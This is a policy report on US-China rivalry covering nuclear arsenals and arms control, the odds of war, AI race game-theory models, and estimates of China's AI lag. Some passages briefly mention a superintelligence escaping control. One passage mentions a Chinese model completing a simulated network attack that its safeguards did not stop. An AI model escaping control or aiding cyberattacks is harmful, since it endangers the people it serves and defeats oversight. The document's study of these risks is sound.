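France has about 290 warheads and Britain about 225. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which makes a launch slower and an accidental one less likely. It may have begun to keep warheads on the missiles of a few mobile units and a submarine.

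The Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and it has since roughly tripled. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although its latest report found that production had slowed in 2024. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. China had 620 in January 2026, so it would have to add about 76 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 during 2030.

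Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the build-up is larger than American estimates suggest, and quotes a former head of US Strategic Command as saying that China had outpaced every earlier estimate. China has room for more weapons because it has built three new fields with up to 320 missile silos. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of these silos now hold missiles. Korda, whose team monitors the fields by commercial satellite, had not found enough evidence to confirm that, but the Pentagon may have relied on secret sources. The public estimates from SIPRI and the Federation are not fully independent, since Kristensen and Korda help produce both.

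A larger arsenal raises the possible death toll, but it does not necessarily make war more likely. If China becomes confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it has less reason to fire early.

### The state of arms control

No treaty now limits any of the three largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. China has never accepted a limit, arguing that the other two should make deep cuts first.

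American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits or schedule of steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, which may be a small opening or may mean nothing.

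The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily gave the United States notice of Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a crisis centre staffed around the clock, as the United States and Russia have done. More ambitiously, all three countries could observe New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to exceed anyway. Britain and France could join these measures without giving up much, and this might make it easier for China to accept them.

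None of these steps would separate China's nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. They would mainly help with false alarms and misread tests, and would help much less in a war that China was losing.

### Effects on climate, food and institutions

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and the soot could rise high enough to block sunlight for years. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would then starve. In its smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about 250 million people starve within two years. In its largest, a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, more than 5 billion starve. The paper assumes that international trade in food would stop.

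A US-China exchange could fall anywhere between these scenarios, depending mostly on how many warheads hit cities. Only the largest would kill at least 5 billion people, which is Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe. Estimates of famine deaths depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which researchers dispute. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a regional war of 100 weapons and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than other researchers had estimated, too little to cause a global famine.

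The effects on institutions are harder to model. Survivors would need working governments, ports, banks and fertiliser plants, and a large nuclear exchange would destroy many of these in the countries that supply much of the world's food and manufactured goods. Whether a collapse of these institutions could be permanent is largely guesswork.

Even a conventional war would harm the world's ability to handle other dangers. US intelligence agencies expect Chinese cyberattacks on US transport if the US intervenes, and unprecedented economic costs if the war is prolonged. The two governments would also be unlikely to share disease samples or agree on limits for AI during the war, and perhaps for decades afterwards.

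### Power transition theory

Some scholars expect China's rise itself to lead to conflict with the United States. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory, arguing that peace is most secure when one state clearly dominates and that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the leader in power. This contradicts the older view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Later scholars usually count a challenger as having caught up once it has 80% of the leader's power.

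Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) popularized a related idea. He examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics object that he chose the cases himself and that only a few involve nuclear weapons. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and under the theory this was because the United States was satisfied with the existing order. That explanation is only as good as the measure of satisfaction, and scholars can be tempted to infer satisfaction from whether a war occurred.

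The theory's implications for the present depend on how one measures power. The economic figures below are from the World Bank, and the military spending figures are from La Nouvelle Tribune.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2024 | about 64% |
| GDP adjusted for local prices, 2024 | about 130% |
| Total military spending, 2025 | 35% |
| Purchases of military equipment, 2024 | 104% |
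| Nuclear stockpile, January 2026 | 17% |

China has passed the United States on two of these measures and is well short of 80% on the other three. The equipment figure comes from a Washington consultancy, and critics say its method of adjusting for Chinese prices inflates the total.

China's satisfaction is also hard to judge. American intelligence describes China as wanting to dominate its region and challenge American leadership, while also prioritizing stable economic relations with Washington. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley agree that war is a serious risk, but for almost the opposite reason. They argue that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth falters and its leaders see their chance slipping away. Both theories predict tension now, so tension alone cannot show which is right.

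### Whether great-power war is becoming rarer

American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and no two great powers have fought a large direct war since. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this peace is part of a long decline in violence, which he credited to trade, democracy and changing attitudes, among other causes.

Bear Braumoeller disputed this in *Only the Dead* (2019). Pinker relied heavily on war deaths relative to world population, a measure that falls when the population grows even if states are just as willing to fight. Braumoeller instead measured how often states used force relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have done so. He found no steady decline in this rate over two centuries, though it dropped after the Cold War. He also did not find that wars had become less deadly.

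His other argument is that most wars are small and a very few are enormous, so a long period without an enormous one is weak evidence of change. Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in 2018 from data on 95 wars fought between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before one could confidently distinguish it from chance.

If great-power wars began at random with a 2% chance each year, the chance of going 73 years without one would be 0.98⁷³, or about 23%, so a gap that long would be unremarkable. But the same gap would be more likely if the true risk had fallen, so it is some evidence for Pinker's view. Nuclear weapons may also have made leaders more careful without making war less deadly if it comes, in which case both men are partly right.

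### Estimates of the chance of war

Published estimates are about different events, so their numbers are comparable only when the definitions match. In *How Likely is World War III?* (2022), Stephen Clare, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power war, put the chance of a direct war between great powers this century at about 45%. He put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10%, and of one that causes human extinction at about 1%. These figures imply that if great powers do fight this century, the chance of a war on at least the scale of the Second World War is roughly one in five, and the chance of extinction is about one in 45. The estimates are one person's judgement and cover all great powers, not only China and the United States.

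For a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. These estimates also cover wars between any states, not just the US and China.

| Estimate | Event | By | Chance | Equivalent constant annual chance |
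|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | Direct war between great powers | 2100 | 45% | 0.8% |
| Clare | War at least as bad as the Second World War | 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Nuclear experts | More than 10 million nuclear deaths | 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | More than 10 million nuclear deaths | 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

Polls about Taiwan produce more alarming figures, partly because they measure how many respondents expect an event, not how probable it is. In an Atlantic Council survey published in February 2025, about 65% of some 350 strategists and other specialists agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. Those respondents thought an attempt more likely than not, or were at least willing to say so, which does not imply a 65% chance of an attempt, let alone of a war with the United States. The American intelligence judgement of March 2026 points against an attempt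 in 2027 but gives no probability.

Small annual chances of war add up over a lifetime. If the chance is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 75 years, that is about 31% if the annual chance is 0.5%, and about 14% if it is 0.2%. Cutting the annual chance from 0.5% to 0.2% would therefore prevent a war in about one in six possible futures.

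The risk varies from year to year, however. A serious crisis over Taiwan that carried a 10% chance of war would add as much risk in one year as 21 ordinary years at 0.5% each.

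## How competition can lower safety

Rivalry between states can also lead to a catastrophe without a war, by giving AI developers a reason to take fewer precautions. In an AI race, each side gives up safety for speed because it fears that the other will win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a short mathematical model that later authors still build on.

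### A simple race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and going from complete precautions to none helps it as much as one extra unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

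A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds in its place. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An American government that bore China no ill will could still have high enmity if it expected the winner to dominate the loser. Sharing the gains would lower enmity. This is the idea behind a windfall clause, in which AI firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model.

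Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, and the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ.

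Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it goes up to that limit:

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The laggard then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

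Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It identifies the safest of several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, any safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 could be an equilibrium, because an unusually reckless laggard would force the leader to cut its precautions further. But a laggard never gains from being that reckless, so the formula is a reasonable prediction.

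The leader in this model would take full precautions if the laggard did too, but it cuts them because the laggard is tempted to take risks. The result is extreme when the teams are exactly level: safety falls to zero at any enmity above zero, because even the smallest cut in precautions wins the race.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table applies their formulas to the case where a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

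| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third. At an enmity of 1, the winner's average safety is therefore also a third, which gives the 67% risk for two teams that know everything.

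In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the three authors. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting precautions slightly, while a team that knows its rival is just ahead can see that a small cut would win. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

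Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table, but it can lower the risk under other conditions. If capabilities range up to 5 instead of 1, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take chances under those conditions, and five teams are rarely all weak. When counting teams, only those with some chance of winning matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, but few of them could pay for the compute behind a frontier model today.

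*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that public information was less dangerous overall than private information, unless the race was highly decisive. A race is more decisive the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. In the 2013 model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Learning about a rival had two opposite effects: states that discovered they were far apart competed less, and states that discovered they were close cut safety drastically. The case for hiding one's progress therefore depends heavily on small leads greatly raising the chance of victory.

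### When safer technology raises the risk

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

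Making the technology safer can then increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so a state uses a weaker one with a 5% chance. Engineers then reduce the 20% to 15%, and the state decides that the powerful version is worth the risk. The safety improvement has therefore raised the state's risk from 5% to 15%, an effect economists call risk compensation. The engineers would have to get the powerful version below 5% for the state's risk to be lower than it was before their work.

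In one of the draft's examples, with enmity at 0.3, the two states can avoid using their riskiest versions if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, and always use them if the chance is less than about 17%. Making a technology safer can raise the risk in this way only if states are still holding back from deploying it. If they already deploy the riskiest version, as they are more likely to do when enmity is high, making it safer reduces the risk. This is a reason to ask, before sharing a safety technique, what it would lead a rival to deploy, but it is not a general argument against safety research.

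A close race can also be safer than an uneven one, contrary to the 2013 result. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an uneven race is dangerous when the laggard is highly hostile and still capable enough to win by cutting corners. If that laggard catches up, it can be more cautious, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. A laggard that has little hope of winning, or is only moderately hostile, tends to hold back until it catches up.

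Stafford and colleagues advise third countries such as Britain not to apply this result literally when deciding whether to help the leader pull away or the laggard catch up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better. That approach is easier to defend, since lower enmity never raised the risk in their model, whereas the effect of a wider or narrower gap depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. In a companion draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that rivals can sometimes avoid a race through a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

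### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that people who argue "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, but it disputes the comparison. Each cell in the tables below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. "Pause" stands for any restraint that has a downside for the country that adopts it.

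Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. The tables differ only in the payoff for racing while the other side pauses, which is 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

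Whether reassurance can work depends on that one number. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Even if China proved that it would pause, the United States would still gain 2 points by racing, so only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would help. In the stag hunt, the United States wants to pause if China does, and races only if it fears that China will race.

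The reassurance needed in the stag hunt depends on how much a country gains by racing while the other pauses. If *p* is the chance that China pauses, pausing is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better if *p* is above one in nine, so even slight trust is enough. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would have to be more than 50% sure that China would pause, and if it were worth 9.9, about 91% sure. At that point the game is nearly a prisoner's dilemma, and very good inspections would be needed to provide enough reassurance.

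Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The stag-hunt payoffs above are theirs, except that the payoffs for the two outcomes where only one side cooperates have been swapped to correct an error. Read in the usual order, their printed table would make cooperating best whatever the other side did, which contradicts their text.

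One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing: the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care most about survival. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control. It would also give whoever ran it enormous power at home, and a rival might go to war to stop the project. So a state that accepts the case for racing should prefer that nobody build such a system.

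Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest on the payoff for racing alone. A state whose rival had stopped could take its time, and in the 2013 model a large enough lead allows full precautions. Such a state might well prefer winning carefully to a mutual pause. Katzke and Futerman could reply that careful development would still be dangerous and concentrate power, but a government may worry less about holding too much power itself than about a rival holding it.

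In one example, the United States races to build superintelligence even though it thinks that doing so has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It races because it thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as loss of control. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, so a state that races for this reason can still respond to reassurance.

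Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give three ranges of *C* under the settings of its first example. The last column converts *C* into enmity as Armstrong and colleagues define it, which here is 1/(1 + *C*).

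| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | What the states do | Enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race (a prisoner's dilemma) | Above 0.39 |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause (a stag hunt) | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does | Below 0.10 |

Reassurance can work only in the middle range. In the top row, governments would first have to fear a catastrophe more or fear losing less.

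Uneven capability makes agreement harder. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, which is twice what a state gains by dropping its precautions, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.9. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they depend on the assumed 15% and on how much luck affects the race. A state that pauses can still win in this model, so "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt.

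Two RAND studies also look at when cooperation is possible. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both readings in a single model that includes beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that risks which accumulate as AI advances could create conditions for cooperation.

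### Restraint when rivals can respond

Governments and companies can change course if a rival cheats, which the tables above leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible only if the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. The paper distinguishes three cases:

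- If the danger is low, lasting restraint is impossible because each firm gains by racing.
- If the danger is moderate, the firms may both race or may both keep pace with the safety threshold.
- If the danger is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

The moderate case resembles a stag hunt. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a self-interested firm race. When both firms hold back, the threat of a renewed race keeps them doing so.

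This threat works only if each firm notices cheating soon enough. In the moderate case, a firm that can keep a new model secret for a long time can build a big lead before its rival notices, and restraint may then fail. Knowing how close a rival is does harm in the 2013 model, where there is no agreement and a team with a close rival is encouraged to cut corners, but under an agreement it helps each side check that the other is complying. Transparency about AI capabilities is therefore safer as part of a deal to slow down than as a substitute for one.

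### Testing the assumptions

All these models simplify, and four of their assumptions matter especially for the United States and China.

One assumption is that a single winner takes most of the prize. The historical evidence for this is mixed at best. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still became its military equal. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if capability jumped very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Researchers can test the assumption by measuring how long followers take to match each new frontier model, and whether that lag grows as AI does more of the research. A growing lag would make the assumption more plausible, and quick imitation would make it less so. Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if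 the penalty for losing is 30% smaller, two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause once *C* is above about 0.8, rather than 1.6. However, if several developers survive the race, each could cause a disaster, so the danger would not end when the first one succeeded.

Another assumption in the models is that safety precautions slow competitors down. Governments have accepted this trade-off with weapons. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted a fast response, though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. In AI, some precautions slow developers more than others. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Competition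 encourages precautions such as this training, which also improve the product, but discourages long tests and pauses.

Even when a precaution slows a developer down, the delay may be small. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory that halves the share of its compute going to capability research reaches the end of the critical stage in 22 months instead of 18, though four months could still be decisive in a close race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) emphasize in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development also harms safety less directly, by leaving safety researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability. The most useful evidence would be developers' own records, especially those showing whether they shorten tests or move staff away from safety work after a rival releases a better model.

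Treating each state as one agent is doubtful, at least for the United States, where several companies compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common limit on research. The racing laboratories get through the critical stage in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, both figures being assumptions taken from a scenario. The common limit lengthens this stage to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The comparison is therefore only illustrative, but it shows how a race could continue inside one country after two governments had agreed to stop racing each other. If a single laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. The White House Accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop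 AI.

Roussel and colleagues add that elections can make leaders favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interests. One could check whether a state acts as one agent by finding cases where its government wanted a company to delay a model and the company had strong reasons to refuse, and seeing which prevailed.

The last assumption is that both sides agree about the danger. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American official who puts the chance of losing control at 10% will hold back if the chance of China going ahead is below 10%. A colleague who puts the chance of losing control at 1% will hold back only if the chance of China going ahead is below 1%. An agreement that reduces the chance of China going ahead to 5% would satisfy the first official but not the second, even though both believe the same things about China.

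States can also misjudge each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. A race can also continue after the fear that started it has gone. American physicists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. By late 1944 American investigators had found documents showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, yet the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

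Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite public statements by scientists, summits, new safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These polls are weak evidence of Chinese opinion, or of whether officials in either country would accept a delay. Researchers could get better evidence by asking officials and AI researchers in both countries the same questions about probabilities, then checking the answers against budgets and release decisions. They would also benefit from knowing what each side thinks the other believes, because in a stag hunt two governments that are equally afraid of AI may still race if neither knows that the other is afraid.

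## What can be established about China's AI capability and aims

The United States and China are in a race to superintelligence only if China is close behind and wants to get there. Researchers can measure how close China is, and most of their estimates from 2026 put it four to nine months behind. It is much harder to know what Chinese leaders and companies want, because most of the evidence is what they choose to say in public.

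### How researchers study Chinese AI

Policy documents are the cheapest source and the easiest to over-read. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks, or merely general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. On one translation China's leaders had endorsed the pursuit of AGI, and on the other they had noticed ChatGPT. Documents also differ in authority, since a State Council opinion directs ministries and a professor's essay directs nobody. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that many American claims about Chinese strengths treat the ambitions in central policy documents as if China had already achieved them. (She studies Chinese AI at GovAI.)

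Benchmarks, sets of test tasks, measure the models directly. But developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to questions that are already public. The research programme SPAR (2026) found that laboratories' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) by almost half. Scores for Chinese models can also be too low, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

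Compute estimates start from the number of chips a company has, or from the size of a model and its training data. They mislead most when people compare figures that cover different things. In January 2025 much of the press reported that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million for the final training run. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase price of the chips, yet many readers compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

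Procurement records are a better guide to priorities than speeches because they show what a buyer was willing to pay for. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, examined about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. From these, it estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. However, such records leave out secret purchases and don't show whether the products worked, and sellers often call ordinary software "intelligent".

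Interviews can supply the reasons behind a decision, which documents usually omit, but interviewees may tailor their answers to an audience. A founder who talks about AGI may be trying to recruit engineers, and an official who talks about cooperation may be repeating the government's position. Foreign researchers mostly meet Chinese experts who speak English and can travel, and those experts may worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do.

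Some researchers track careers instead. Qian cites work that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it doesn't measure how many researchers now never leave, because everyone in the sample had already left. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad, which is compatible with the first finding. Career studies also tend to identify "top" researchers by their publications, so they miss people at companies that have stopped publishing.

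### The measured lead

The American lead in months is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model that did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, gives 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. American models therefore passed Kimi's level between five and eight months before Kimi's release. Each score is uncertain by several points, which could change this estimate by months.

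Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight months. It used a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

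*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled them so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI is an arm of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do. The size of the gap varied enormously between tests:

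| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private | 78% | 44% |
| Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% |

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% early in the year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the scores as 81.1 and 83.4, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) presents the gap as the smallest on record. The small gap does not show that China has caught up, because a few points on one test cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on it have been rising. If American models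 took half a year to gain their last two points, for example, a 3% gap would mean a lag of about six months.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, produced a similar dispute in July 2026. It beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a shock among American policymakers, who had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

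A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models got past step 28. Still, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never took full control of a target, while the American models succeeded in about 20. These tests were preliminary and covered only one field.

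A few weeks earlier, the older Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap for open-weight models had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI warned that these results are a poor guide to how fast such models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. By October, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability (*Open-weight models*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind.

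| Measured by | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and best closed, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
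| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching an American model 3.4 months older, while the best American model scored 60 (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The time a Chinese company will need to reach 60 may differ from that lag, and could be much longer if American progress has sped up in the meantime. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so every public measure of their lead is too small.

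### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers give access only through their own services. People often quote it as China's distance from the United States, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral have released open-weight models. The lag might grow if Alibaba closed all its models and would vanish if OpenAI published its best one, though neither decision would itself change China's ability to build such models.

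The two gaps have also differed in practice, with open-weight models trailing by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and Chinese models by an average of seven since 2023. For much of that time, Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the strongest open-weight models. Since then the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the two comparisons now involve nearly the same models.

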